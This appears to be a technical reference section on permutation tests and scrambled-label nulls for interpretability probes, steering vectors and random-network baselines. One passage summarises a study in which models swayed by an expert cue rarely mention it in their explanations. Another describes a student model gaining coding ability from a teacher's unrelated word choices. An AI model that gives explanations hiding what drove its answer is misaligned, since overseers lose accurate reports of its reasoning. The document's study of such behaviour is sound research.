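Neither of the shuffles above would reveal this. After a row-level shuffle, the two Paris prompts have different labels with probability 4/7, so recognizing cities no longer helps. The reruns score near chance, which makes the real result look impressive. To expose the problem, the researcher has to shuffle labels by city, so that Paris gets the same label in both templates. Recognizing cities then works as well in the reruns as it did on the real labels.

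In *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017), Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues developed this test for classifiers that diagnose Parkinson's disease from smartphone recordings. They used voice recordings from 11 men with the disease and 11 men without it, matched by age, with at least 100 recordings from each man. They trained a classifier on a random half of the recordings and tested it on the other half, so the same men appeared in both. It reached an AUC of 0.952, which would be excellent for a diagnostic test.

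The researchers then shuffled the diagnoses man by man, before splitting the data, and retrained the classifier on each of 10,000 shuffles. The median AUC on the shuffled diagnoses was 0.954, and the p-value was 0.58, because the classifier had mostly learned to recognize 22 voices. When the researchers instead put all of each man's recordings in the same half, the null distribution moved to about 0.5, and the classifier trained on the real diagnoses still did no better than the null (p = 0.72). Classifiers trained on data from a finger-tapping task also recognized individuals, but they did better with the real diagnoses than with shuffled ones (p = 0.014).

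Chaibub Neto and colleagues explain that shuffling by person tests whether the classifier recognizes the disease, while shuffling by recording tests whether it recognizes either the disease or the person. The voice classifier would therefore have passed the second test easily. To test for recognition of the person alone, they shuffled the voice features across recordings and used the median of the person-level null as the test statistic. This required training 300,000 classifiers, with 300 label shuffles for each of 1,000 feature shuffles.

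A null can be centered above chance even when people have no distinctive signatures unrelated to the disease. In one simulation, the only systematic difference between people was the disease, and the person-level null still had a median AUC of 0.55, because a shuffle rarely divides the true patients evenly between the two new labels and some of the real signal stays usable.

Similar leaks appear in brain recordings. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* (2026) trained a classifier only to identify whose recording it was given, then looked up that person's diagnosis. This identified depression with an AUC of 1.000. A classifier trained on the diagnoses themselves scored 0.9996 when people appeared in both training and test sets, and 0.939 when they did not. The recordings probably do contain a real signal of depression, but the higher score couldn't have shown it,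 because recognizing people was enough to score that high.

Moving whole groups also shows how little data there is. *The NERVE-ML (neural engineering reproducibility and validity essentials for machine learning) checklist* (2025) discusses a data set of 58,135 brain recordings from only 26 people and argues that the number of people limits the conclusions. In the city example, there are only six ways to label the cities, or three if swapping the class names doesn't count as a new labeling. With three labelings, the p-value can't go below 1/3, however many templates the researcher writes. Eight cities would lower the minimum to 1/35.

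The method requires every member of a group to have the same label. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) note in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, a later version of the work, that it doesn't apply directly when one person has several labels, such as mild disease in one month and severe disease in another. They suggest restricted permutations as a possible solution. Data sets of true and false statements often have this structure, since "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" are about the same city but have different labels. The natural scramble there is to shuffle labels within each city.

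### Sign flips within matched pairs

To get a steering vector from matched pairs, the researcher might pair Paris with Tokyo and Rome with Delhi in each template and average the four Asian-minus-European differences. The corresponding scramble, which Vicidomini used, swaps the labels in a randomly chosen set of pairs. Four pairs give 2^4 = 16 possible combinations of swaps.

A sign flip preserves what the two prompts have in common and the length and axis of their difference. It destroys only the consistent orientation across pairs. Because the axes survive, the rerun's direction can retain some of the real signal, which matters for steering vectors. The null hypothesis is that each difference was equally likely to point either way, and rejecting it means the differences point the same way more than chance would explain.

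Flipping pairs independently can overstate the evidence if some pairs are near copies of others. The Paris–Tokyo difference is likely to be similar in both templates. Suppose there were ten templates, and the Paris–Tokyo difference was identical in all of them, as was the Rome–Delhi difference. Suppose also that these two differences were equally long and perpendicular, so that no continent direction existed. If the test statistic is the length of the average difference, a rerun can match the real result only if all ten Paris–Tokyo flips agree with each other and all ten Rome–Delhi flips do too. This happens about 4 times in a million, so the test would appear to provide overwhelming evidence for a shared direction even though none exists.

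Flipping each city pair in all ten templates at once fixes this. Only four combinations are then possible, and they all give an average of the same length, so the p-value is 1.

### Failures of exchangeability

In the city and voice examples, the shuffled data lacked some structure that the real data would have had even under the null hypothesis of interest. The real and shuffled data sets were therefore not exchangeable under that hypothesis, so the proof that the p-value is valid didn't apply.

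In *Discriminative Calibration*, Yao and Domke (2023) found a clear example while checking software for Bayesian inference, which estimates unknown parameters from data. They draw a true parameter, simulate data from it, and have the software propose several plausible values given those data. This gives a batch of examples that share the same simulated data, one with the true parameter and the rest with the software's proposals. They then use a classifier to try to tell the true parameter from the proposals, which should be impossible if the software is correct.

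Yao and Domke show that a permutation test gives non-uniform p-values for correct software if it shuffles the "true" and "proposed" labels across all the batches. A threshold of 0.05 then does not give a false positive rate of 5 percent. This happens because every real batch contains exactly one true parameter, but shuffling across batches gives some batches two and others none. Shuffling labels only within each batch restores the uniform distribution.

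Multiple-choice questions have the same structure. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell correct answer options from incorrect ones on eight questions with four options each. The reruns should use only shuffles that give each question exactly one correct option. There are about 10.5 million ways to distribute eight "correct" labels over the 32 options, and only 4^8 = 65,536 of them, or 0.6 percent, meet this condition.

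A shuffle can also be valid for one null hypothesis but misleading for the one the researcher wants to test. DiCiccio and colleagues distinguish the sharp null hypothesis, that two groups have identical distributions, from the weak one, that they have the same value of some quantity, such as the mean. Shuffling guarantees the false positive rate only under the sharp null.

For example, suppose that two classes have the same true mean activation along some fixed direction. One class has 100 prompts with a standard deviation of 3, and the other has 900 prompts with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the two sample means then has a standard deviation of 0.30. Shuffling moves most of the highly variable prompts into the larger class, where each one has less effect on the mean, so the null distribution has a standard deviation of only 0.14. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level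 would therefore report a difference in means about 36 percent of the time, even though the classes differ only in spread.

This problem disappears in large samples if the classes are the same size. Otherwise, DiCiccio and colleagues recommend dividing the difference by its estimated standard error, recomputed for each shuffle. This divisor measures the noise in the difference itself, unlike the one that caused trouble for Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen.

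### Scrambles of the output

When the search scores a direction by its effect on the model's output, as in steering and patching, the researcher can keep the classes unchanged and scramble the target outputs.

Arbitrary relabeling gives each class a meaningless target. The search might have to make the model answer "spoon" for European cities and "violin" for Asian ones. This keeps every difference between European and Asian cities and removes only the sensible connection between class and answer. If the reruns do as well as the real search, the optimizer can attach the class to any word. The arbitrary words in CausalGym raised the same concern about DAS. Rejecting the null means that the model connects the classes to "Europe" and "Asia" more readily than to arbitrary words.

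Giving the classes arbitrary new names is useless for testing a probe. The fit doesn't depend on what the classes are called, so renaming them "spoon" and "violin" changes nothing. Every rerun ties with the real result, so the p-value is always 1.

One way to scramble interchange interventions is to mismatch the base and source prompts. With Paris as the base and Tokyo as the source, the patched model should answer "Asia". The scramble keeps each base with its target but reassigns the sources at random, so Paris might keep the target "Asia" while its source becomes Rome. With eight prompts, each used once as a base and once as a source, there are 8! = 40,320 possible assignments. Rejecting the null hypothesis means the content of the source matters.

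The choice of pairs affects how much we can learn from shuffling the sources. If every source comes from the continent that the base is not in, that continent is always the correct answer. An intervention that reverses the model's answer will then succeed, whatever it takes from the source. Including sources from the same continent as the base prevents this. Shuffling the targets instead of the sources would scramble more, because it also breaks the link between target and base.

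Random target behaviors suit steering vectors optimized to produce a particular output. If the real vector makes the model answer "Asia" to everything, each rerun could optimize for a different word from a list, with the same prompts, optimizer and limit on vector length. These reruns don't permute the data, so exchangeability requires that, under the null hypothesis, the real behavior is like a random draw from the list.

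A rejection then means that the search produces this behavior more easily than a typical one on the list. But "Asia" would probably beat a list of rare words just because the model already gives it a reasonable probability in these prompts. The list should contain words that are about as probable as the real target before any steering.

### Side effects of a shuffle

Even a well-chosen scramble can change something the researcher meant to hold fixed, such as class balance. Permuting the existing labels keeps the class sizes, but drawing new labels by coin flip can change them. Eight coin flips split four and four only 27 percent of the time.

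A row-level shuffle can also change the class balance within the training and test sets. Suppose the researcher trains on one template and tests on the other, and both sets have two cities from each continent. The shuffle preserves this balance in 36 of the 70 possible label assignments. In the others, the class that is more common in the training set is less common in the test set. A probe that only guesses the more common training class would score 50 percent on the real labels and average 37 percent over the shuffles, so it would appear to be 13 points better than the null. Shuffling within each template avoids this. If the researcher used the labels to create a balanced random split, each rerun should create its own balanced split from the shuffled labels.

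Shuffling only the training labels is legitimate when prompts are independent, but when they are grouped, it hides the leak that the group shuffle was supposed to expose. Suppose a probe recognizes all four cities perfectly, and the test set contains the same cities in the other template. If the researcher shuffles the labels by city before splitting, every rerun scores 100 percent, which correctly shows that recognizing cities is enough for a perfect score. If the researcher shuffles only the training labels, one of the six possible labelings scores 100 percent, four score 50 percent and one scores 0 percent. The average is 50 percent, which makes the leak hard to see.

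Shuffling can also change how often each target word appears. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, faced this problem when testing whether one model can pass an ability to another through unrelated text. They trained a copy of a small language model to write better code. They then gave this "teacher" thousands of prompts asking it to choose between two ordinary words, such as "jacket" and "tie", where the original model was almost equally likely to choose either. A "student", another copy of the original model, trained only on 5,664 of these one-word answers. Its score on a coding benchmark rose from 43.3 to 51.2 percent.

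A student's score is evidence of a transferred ability only if it depends on which answer went with which prompt. An ordinary shuffle reassigns the teacher's choices of first or second option among the prompts. But if the teacher chose "jacket" in 60 of the 80 prompts that offered it, a shuffle might reduce that to about 40. The real and shuffled training data would then contain different numbers of "jacket" answers, and this alone could explain a difference in the students' scores.

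Zhang and colleagues therefore built what they call an exact nuisance-matched permutation. Each prompt gets one of its own two words, subject to these conditions:

- Every word appears exactly as often as in the teacher's answers.
- Among prompts where the original model was about equally undecided, the scrambled answers disagree with that model as often as the teacher's did.
- The scrambled answers agree with the teacher on half of the prompts.

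Finding such an assignment is an integer program, a search over yes-or-no choices under exact constraints, and a standard solver finds one in seconds if it exists. The student trained on this matched scramble scored 45.9 percent, and the one trained on the ordinary shuffle scored 46.2 percent. The real student scored 5.3 points higher than the first (95 percent interval 1.2 to 9.6) and 5.0 points higher than the second, so word frequency does not explain its advantage. But the student trained on the matched scramble showed about a third of the real student's improvement over the original model.

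This was a control condition, not a full null distribution, and the p-value formula would not work with it as it stands. Requiring agreement on only half of the prompts excludes the teacher's actual answers, and balanced permutations have the same defect. To get a p-value, a researcher could drop that condition and draw the assignment for each rerun uniformly at random from all those that satisfy the other two, including the real one. The null hypothesis would be that all of those assignments were equally probable. Adding constraints makes the comparison more specific, but too many leave few assignments, or none except the real one.

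### Randomizing the network's weights

All the scrambles above keep the trained network. But a network's structure can produce patterns that look like findings even when the labels mean nothing. *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* trained networks from scratch on shuffled labels. These networks predicted new data no better than chance, yet the importance scores of their internal nodes were similar across training runs. Getting the same result with several random seeds is therefore weak evidence that the result reflects the labels.

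*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes keeping the labels and randomizing the network instead. The researcher builds B networks with the same architecture and random weights, runs the whole interpretability method on each, and compares the resulting statistics with the trained network's. The p-value formula is the same as for shuffled labels. The paper applies this to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each.

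The first task was to predict the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from movie reviews, using probes on each layer of BERT. Every layer of the trained network beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the random networks. The later layers were trending that way. Shuffling the labels would almost certainly have given a low p-value at every layer. The words of a review carry a lot of information about its sentiment, and enough of it survives random layers for a probe to find.

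The second task was to predict parts of speech in 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack part-of-speech information. Much of it is already in the token embeddings, so the relevant quantity is how much the trained layers add.

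The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the representations of their names in Pythia-160M, a small language model. The paper kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variance in the coordinates. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38 percent, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the end of the network, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. Training had therefore put geographic information into the later layers, but a large part of what a probe finds there was already in the embeddings.

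Shuffled labels test whether the activations contain information about the label, and random weights test whether training made that information easier to find. A paper that says a model "represents" sentiment may mean either, and the BERT example would pass one test and fail the other. The comparison with random weights can mislead because a random network's activations can vary along many more or fewer dimensions than a trained network's, which may make the same search stronger or weaker for reasons unrelated to the label. For interventions, random networks are a demanding comparison because DAS can find subspaces that appear to work even in some of them.

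The paper also lists milder options, such as randomizing one block of layers, using a partly trained checkpoint or randomly rotating the activations. Rotation wouldn't help with an ordinary linear probe, because the fitted direction rotates along with the activations and the accuracy stays the same.

### The scrambles side by side

The counts below are for the eight city prompts and include the real arrangement.

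| Scramble | Destroys | Keeps | Count | What a rejection means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row-level shuffle | Every link between prompts and labels | Class sizes | 70 | The labels are related to something in the activations |
| Shuffle within template | Links between labels and prompts of the same template | Class sizes in each template | 36 | The labels are related to something besides the template |
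| Shuffle of whole cities | The link between city and continent | Agreement between prompts about the same city | 6 | The result needs more than recognizing individual cities |
| Sign flips within pairs | The consistent orientation of the differences | The length and axis of each difference | 16, or 4 with city pairs flipped as blocks | The differences share a direction |
| Arbitrary relabeling | The sensible connection between class and answer | The classes themselves | One per choice of words | The model connects these classes to these answers more readily than to arbitrary words |
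| Mismatched base and source pairs | The link between source and target | The link between base and target | 40,320 | The content of the source matters |
| Random target behaviors | The particular behavior wanted | Prompts, optimizer and vector length | One per behavior on the list | This behavior is easier to produce than others on the list |
| Random network weights | What the network learned in training | Architecture, prompts and labels | Unlimited | Training made the information easier to find |

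## Probes and class-mean directions refitted on shuffled labels

The rerun test takes the least compute for probes and class-mean directions. A researcher runs the model on the prompts once, stores the activations in a matrix H with one row per prompt, and repeats only the fit for each shuffle of the labels.

### What one rerun does

For a logistic-regression probe, a rerun shuffles the labels, splits the prompts into training and test sets, fits the probe on the training set and scores it on the test set. Most probes use an L2 penalty, which adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the training loss to discourage large weights. Each rerun repeats any tuning of λ, but a λ fixed in advance can stay the same. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) kept λ fixed while refitting classifiers of linguistic features on 10,000 shuffles.

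A class-mean direction can be computed without an optimizer as w = Hᵀc, where c has the entry +1/n_1 for each of the n_1 prompts in one class and −1/n_0 for each of the n_0 prompts in the other. Shuffling the labels only rearranges the entries of c, so multiplying Hᵀ by a matrix whose columns are 200 shuffled copies of c gives all 200 directions at once. With 1,000 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, this takes about 800 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in under a second.

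The two methods are closely related. A fitted logistic probe satisfies

λw = Σ (y_i − p_i) h_i

where y_i is 1 or 0 and p_i is the predicted probability. A very heavy penalty keeps w near zero, so every p_i is close to the share of positive prompts, and the sum becomes proportional to the difference of class means. A class-mean direction is therefore what a logistic probe turns into as λ grows.

### Accuracy on the training data

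A lightly penalized probe with more dimensions than prompts fits any labels perfectly, by Cover's result, so its training accuracy is perfect on both real and shuffled labels and the p-value is always 1.

A heavier penalty lowers the training accuracy on shuffled labels, and the class-mean direction shows how far it can fall. Each training prompt helps to set the direction and so pulls it toward itself, which makes the prompt more likely to land on the correct side. The other prompts add noise. If the activations are centered and similar in length and the classes are balanced, the training accuracy on shuffled labels is roughly

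Φ(√(r/N))

where N is the number of prompts and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The participation ratio r measures how many dimensions the activations effectively use. It is (Σ s_k)² / Σ s_k², where s_k is the variance along the k-th principal component. It equals the full dimension if the variance is evenly spread, and is close to 1 if one component dominates.

With 1,000 prompts and variance spread evenly across 4,096 dimensions, the heaviest penalty lowers training accuracy on shuffled labels only from 100 to 98 percent. It can lower it to 71 percent if the effective dimension r is 300, and to 59 percent if r is 50. Training accuracy therefore has no single chance level, and two labs with the same number of prompts could have very different nulls.

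A test can still use the training data if the statistic doesn't saturate. *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2013) develops such a test for genetics and similar fields. The test fits a direction to two classes, projects the data onto it, and measures the separation, then refits the direction on every shuffle. In one example, both classes have 50 points drawn from the same 1,000-dimensional Gaussian. The fitted direction separates them cleanly, but the refitted directions also separate the shuffled classes cleanly, so the test doesn't reject the null hypothesis.

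For the class-mean direction in this example, the two sample means are about 6.3 standard deviations apart by chance alone, and the projected classes barely overlap. If the true means were 2 standard deviations apart, the distance would rise only to about 6.6. Because the null distribution is narrow, this is roughly 2.2 of its standard deviations above its mean, so the signal is detectable, but not by looking at a plot of the projected data.

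Wei and colleagues also found that the choice of statistic can change which hypothesis the test addresses. They compared a Gaussian class with a heavier-tailed class that had the same mean. The test did not reject when it used the distance between the projected means, but it did when that distance was divided by the within-class spread (a t-statistic). Each training point pulls the direction toward itself in proportion to its squared length. With the real labels, the points in a class have similar lengths, so their projections shift by similar amounts. A shuffle mixes long and short vectors in each class, which increases the spread and lowers the shuffled t-statistics. DiCiccio and colleagues recommended dividing by the standard error for a direction fixed in advance, to avoid falsely rejecting equal means. For a class-mean direction refitted on its own training data, the division can cause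 that error. Wei and colleagues proved that the undivided distance gives an exact test of equal means for Gaussian classes of equal size.

When the real signal is strong, some of it survives in any shuffle that resembles the real labels. *Measure of Strength of Evidence for Visually Observed Differences between Subpopulations* (2021) therefore draws only balanced permutations, which moves the null mean closer to zero and makes the test more powerful. But Hemerik and Goeman's objection to balanced permutations applies here too, so the more powerful test loses its guarantee on false positives.

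### Accuracy on held-out data

Most probing papers report held-out accuracy, and the null distribution for accuracy is usually centered close to chance. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on 13 language models to sort activations into three classes by the state of the retrieved evidence. Accuracy was 0.69 to 0.91 with the real labels. With shuffled labels it averaged 0.332 and ranged from 0.326 to 0.341 across models, about what guessing among three classes would give.

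The spread of the null distribution is harder to guess than its center. The number of independent test prompts that a fixed probe classifies correctly follows a binomial distribution. Cross-validation splits the prompts into parts (folds) and tests on each fold in turn after training on the rest. *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)*, a guide to software for brain imaging, warns that cross-validated accuracies are not binomial and that binomial tests on them can produce too many false positives. The training sets overlap, so errors in different folds are not independent. Rerunning the whole cross-validation on shuffled labels avoids the need to model this dependence.

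The reruns also have to average over the same number of repeats as the real analysis. *Covariance-based analysis of spindle-band EEG during declarative and non-declarative odor cueing* does this, running five rounds of five-fold cross-validation for each of 1,000 shuffles. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), the real score is a median over ten repeats, but each of the 10,000 null scores comes from a single cross-validation, so the paper describes its p-values as approximate. They are probably too high, because the score from a single run varies more than a median of ten.

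*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) trained probes to predict whether vision-language models would answer correctly. It chose a layer using the real labels, then shuffled the training labels and refitted the probes at that layer only. It presents the shuffled scores as a reference and doesn't convert them into p-values, which is appropriate because the shuffled runs didn't repeat the layer selection.

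### Null means below chance

The null distribution for a held-out AUC can be centered far from 0.5, so the reruns are needed to locate it. In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) tested an L2-penalized logistic regression on random features and random labels. Under leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one example at a time, the average AUC was 0.23.

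The cause is a small imbalance in the training data. Suppose there are 100 prompts, 50 in each class. Holding out a positive prompt leaves 49 positives among 99, or 49.5 percent. Holding out a negative one leaves 50 among 99, or 50.5 percent. A probe with no signal to fit predicts roughly the share of positives in its training set, so it gives held-out positive prompts slightly lower scores than negative ones. The differences are tiny, but AUC depends only on the ranking, so a model that always predicted the training share would get an AUC of exactly 0.

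The bias was much smaller for random forests and nearest-neighbor classifiers, which both averaged 0.48, because their predictions follow the class share in the training data less closely. A class-mean direction scored by projection alone should also largely avoid the bias. It has no intercept that shifts with the class share, and on shuffled labels the two class means are equal on average, whichever label the researcher holds out.

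The bias also affects real data. Across 49 benchmark data sets, the median AUC of logistic regression was 0.74 with ordinary leave-one-out and 0.81 after Austin and colleagues corrected it by dropping one training example of the class opposite to the held-out example. Giving every fold the same class balance also corrects the bias, but it isn't always possible. Five-example folds can't be half positive, and even the best available balance left the average AUC below 0.45. Leave-one-out also makes heavy penalties look worse than they are during tuning, because a heavier penalty pushes predictions toward the class share in the training set.

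Shuffled-label reruns that repeat the real run's cross-validation have the same bias, so the null AUC is centered near 0.23. A real AUC of 0.5 could therefore be evidence of a signal, which a researcher would miss by treating 0.5 as chance. Reusing folds balanced on the real labels can cause a false positive, because it lowers the null AUCs but not the real one.

Null means can be displaced for other reasons. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, had two language models translate psychological theories into small programs and used an AUC to measure whether programs built from the same theory could be matched by their behavior. As a control, Panossian deliberately misaligned the programs' responses and recomputed the AUC 16,384 times in each of four analyses. Three of the shuffled means were within 0.002 of 0.5, but the fourth was 0.436. There was no probe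 and no cross-validation, so the explanation above doesn't apply, and Panossian doesn't offer another. The real AUC in that analysis was 0.469, which looks worse than chance next to 0.5 but was 0.026 above its own shuffled baseline. (The result was still far from significant.)

Subtracting a null mean that has shifted away from chance is misleading when the real result is strong. A probe with a strong signal no longer predicts the class share in its training data, so the bias that shifted the null mean mostly disappears. If the real AUC is 0.95 and the null mean is 0.23, the difference of 0.72 exaggerates how much the labels contributed, a problem the p-value doesn't have.

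### The Granularity Axis

In *The Granularity Axis*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that tracks the social scale of the role a language model is playing. They used 75 roles, 15 at each of five levels, from individuals such as a worried parent to national and global figures such as the president of the World Bank. They collected 90,000 responses per model and averaged the activations into one vector for each role. The axis is the average vector for the top two levels minus the average vector for the bottom two.

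In Qwen3-8B, the roles' positions along this axis have a rank correlation of 0.947 with their levels. The axis is also almost parallel to the first principal component of the role vectors, with a cosine of 0.972. But the labels of 60 of the 75 roles went into building the axis, so some of the ordering is there by construction. Qin and colleagues therefore computed four permutation nulls, each with B = 20,000:

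| Null | Rank order, Qwen3-8B | Rank order, Llama-3.1-8B | Cosine, Qwen3-8B | Cosine, Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffle all 75 labels and rebuild the axis | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.0011 | 0.0007 |
| Shuffle the 60 endpoint roles between the two ends and rebuild | 0.154 | 0.090 | 0.0026 | 0.0016 |
| Contrast 30 random roles with 30 others | 0.132 | 0.072 | 0.0014 | 0.0011 |
| Keep the observed axis and shuffle the labels | 1/20,001 | 1/20,001 | – | – |

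The entries are p-values. The rank p-value is the smallest that 20,000 shuffles can produce when the axis stays fixed, but it is above the usual significance threshold whenever the axis is rebuilt. Qin and colleagues explain that the rebuilt nulls account for the selection of the endpoint roles, while the fixed-axis null takes the observed axis as given.

The fixed-axis test is too easy to pass because the axis is fitted to the real labels and not refitted for each shuffle. Suppose the 75 role vectors were pure noise in 4,096 dimensions. The same recipe would still put the bottom two levels at one end, the top two at the other and the middle level in between, for a rank correlation of about 0.88. Shuffled labels would almost never come close to that correlation on the same axis, so the p-value would again be 1/20,001.

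The other three tests are harder to interpret because real role vectors are far from pure noise. In Qwen3-8B, the first principal component holds 53 percent of their variance, and the participation ratio is only 3.39. Even a contrast between two random groups of roles tends to align with that component, and the roles' positions along the contrast typically correlate with their positions on the component at around 0.9. The levels also follow the first component, so a random contrast often orders the roles by level nearly as well as the real one does.

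This explanation holds only if the rebuilt axes were scored against the original levels, as the p-values imply. With so few effective dimensions, an axis rebuilt from shuffled levels would correlate with those levels at only about √(3.39/75), or 0.2, and would essentially never reach 0.947. A rerun as defined in this reference scores each rebuilt axis on its own shuffled levels, so it would almost certainly give the lowest possible p-value.

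The rank evidence is weak because the ordering belongs to the main direction of variation among the roles, so almost any contrast would have found it. This doesn't make the ordering an overfitting artifact. In the cosine tests, the real contrast lies closer to that main direction than random contrasts do. Tests against the four nulls don't support an ordering between the top two levels (p = 0.31 to 0.42). The axis construction treated those levels as one group, so it did nothing to order them.

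### Correctness and self-judgment

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied directions that are supposed to show whether a model's answer is correct. Models usually endorse their correct answers when asked, so such a direction might track the model's own judgment instead. Lu sorted answers into four groups by whether they were correct and whether the model endorsed them, then built two class-mean contrasts from the group averages. One separates endorsed from rejected answers, and the other separates correct from incorrect ones.

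Lu fitted the correctness and self-judgment directions on math problems and tested them on questions about film casts, then did the reverse. Both tests used only answers where correctness and self-judgment disagreed. The statistic was the self-judgment direction's AUC for predicting self-judgment minus the correctness direction's AUC for predicting correctness. Lu averaged it over a fixed range of middle-to-late layers, so there was no best-layer selection to repeat on shuffled labels. Across four models and both transfers, the differences ranged from 0.138 to 0.761.

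To build the null distribution, Lu shuffled the labels in the fitting data 100 times, each time rebuilding the directions and scoring them on the unchanged test answers. All eight null means were within 0.01 of zero. No shuffle matched a real result, so every p-value was 1/101, or 0.0099, the smallest possible with 100 shuffles. The effect of 0.138, whose null had a 95 percent range reaching 0.046, has the same p-value as the effect of 0.761, whose null range reached 0.141.

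The smallest possible p-value, 0.0099, is also too large to survive correction for multiple testing. Multiplying it by eight, the simplest correction for eight tests, gives 0.079, so none of the results could have passed at 0.05, however large the effect. With 159 shuffles, all eight could have passed.

Lu also compared the results with random directions of similar length. The shuffled-label null was wider than the random-direction null in seven of the eight transfers, and more than twice as wide in two of them. Unlike random vectors, averages of real activations lean toward the directions in which activations vary most, as in the role example.

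The shuffles don't establish what a correctness direction represents. Lu fitted another direction using only correctness labels. In all eight transfers, it tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that the model rejected, with AUCs of 0.567 to 0.874. Such a direction could easily beat a shuffled-label null and look like a correctness detector on ordinary answers, because correctness and endorsement mostly agree there, and the problem appeared only in cases where they disagreed.

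### Repeated concept vectors and control tasks

Interpretability researchers were refitting directions many times well before the current interest in language models. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) for image classifiers. To find a direction for "striped", the method trains a linear classifier to separate activations on striped images from activations on random images. The TCAV score for a class such as zebras is the share of zebra images for which a small step along this direction raises the network's zebra score.

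A random set of images would also produce a concept vector, so Kim and colleagues retrain the vector, typically 500 times, against different batches of random images. They keep the concept only if a t-test, corrected for multiple tests, shows that the average score differs from 0.5.

This was an early attempt to account for the fitting procedure, but the 500 runs don't form a shuffled-target null. Every run uses the same striped images, so the runs measure how stable the real result is. The value for a meaningless concept, 0.5, is assumed rather than measured.

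That assumption can fail badly. In a simplified case, the "concept" is itself a random set of images, each direction is a difference of means between equally large sets, and all zebra images have the same gradient. Every run uses the same concept images, which shift all 500 directions the same way, so the t-test would accept the meaningless concept about 90 percent of the time. A better test would repeat the whole procedure with a new random set in place of the striped images each time, then compare the average score for the striped images with the averages from the random sets.

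Hewitt and Liang's control tasks (2019) test how much a probe can memorize. In the part-of-speech version, each distinct word gets a random tag that stays the same in the training and test data. A probe can do well on held-out text in this task only by memorizing which tag goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, and they prefer probes with high selectivity.

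Memorization can raise the control accuracy far above chance, as with the shuffle of whole cities. Selectivity measures how far the probe's accuracy on the real labels exceeds its control accuracy, but it doesn't provide a p-value. Computing one would require many random assignments that are exchangeable with the real one under the null hypothesis.

Some later papers use "control task" to mean an ordinary shuffle. In *From Seeds to Semantics*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the random noise an image generator starts with to predict what it will draw. Their control task permutes the targets separately within the training, validation and test sets. The shuffled labels follow no rule that carries over from training to test, so the expected held-out accuracy is chance, however much the probe can memorize.

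## Steering vectors refitted on scrambled labels or random behaviors

Each rerun refits the steering vector on scrambled targets, inserts it into the model, and records how the output changes. Inserting the vector creates two problems that probes don't have. Vectors of equal length can disturb the model by very different amounts, and a vector fitted to scrambled labels may still steer toward the real behavior. Both problems matter when interpreting Eftekharizadeh's finding that scrambled cue labels reproduce most of an apparent effect.

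### The cue experiment

Eftekharizadeh asked whether models use the cause of an answer when they explain it. The experiment used a sentence in which a domain expert endorses a wrong option. Adding this sentence to 2,116 questions raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models and by 30 points in a smaller fourth model. The models' explanations mentioned the expert in only 0.4 to 6.4 percent of cases.

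In the main test, the prompt contains the question, the answer X and the words "Why did you choose (X)? Because". The prompt gives X as the answer even on questions where the model had resisted the expert, so an intervention can change the explanation but not the answer. Each question also has a second version in which the expert endorses X′, a different wrong option.

Eftekharizadeh modeled the state on question i, when the expert endorses option c, as a part that depends on the question, a part that depends on the option, and noise:

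h_ic = α_i + β_c + noise

Subtracting one version of the question from the other removes α_i and leaves a contrast:

d_i = h_i(X′) − h_i(X) = β_X′ − β_X + noise

Least squares estimates all the β's from the contrasts on many questions, so contrasts between A and C and between C and E help to estimate the one between A and E. For a question held out of the fit, the cue direction v is the estimated β_X′ − β_X, rescaled to length 1. An earlier version averaged all the contrasts into a single direction. It failed before any intervention, because the expert endorses different options on different questions and one axis couldn't represent them all.

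The edit takes place at the last token before the answer. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer by how well the β's predicted held-out contrasts on a separate set of questions, so the reruns don't have to repeat the choice. There are two interventions:

- Erasing removes the state's component along v, giving h − (h·v)v.
- Replacing gives that component the value it has when the expert endorses X′. This is an interchange intervention in one dimension.

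The statistic uses the next-token probabilities just before the explanation begins. It is 0 if the edit changes nothing, and 1 if the edit moves the probabilities as far toward the X′ version as changing the expert's recommendation does.

### The nulls and the gate

For the shuffled-label null, Eftekharizadeh randomly relabeled the options in each training question separately, so a contrast between A and C might be treated as one between E and B. Eftekharizadeh then reran the fit on the same contrasts. The held-out question kept its own X and X′, but its direction was computed from the β's fitted to the scrambled labels. The covariance-matched null used a random direction with the same covariance as the activations.

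Relabeling each question separately changes the structure of the data. On the questions for Llama-3.2-3B, a scrambled training set had a median of 181 distinct option pairs, while the real ones had 46 to 50. (The paper reports up to seven options, but 181 pairs would need at least 14.) The real and scrambled data sets are therefore not exchangeable. Applying one relabeling to all the questions would preserve the structure, and each held-out question would then get the real direction for some other pair of options. That would be a good test of whether the particular pair matters.

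Eftekharizadeh's decision rule divided the size of the null's effect by the size of the cue direction's effect and required the upper end of the ratio's 95 percent confidence interval to be below 0.50. The cue direction's effect also had to differ reliably from zero. A second criterion required the null effect to be within 0.10 of zero, which it always was.

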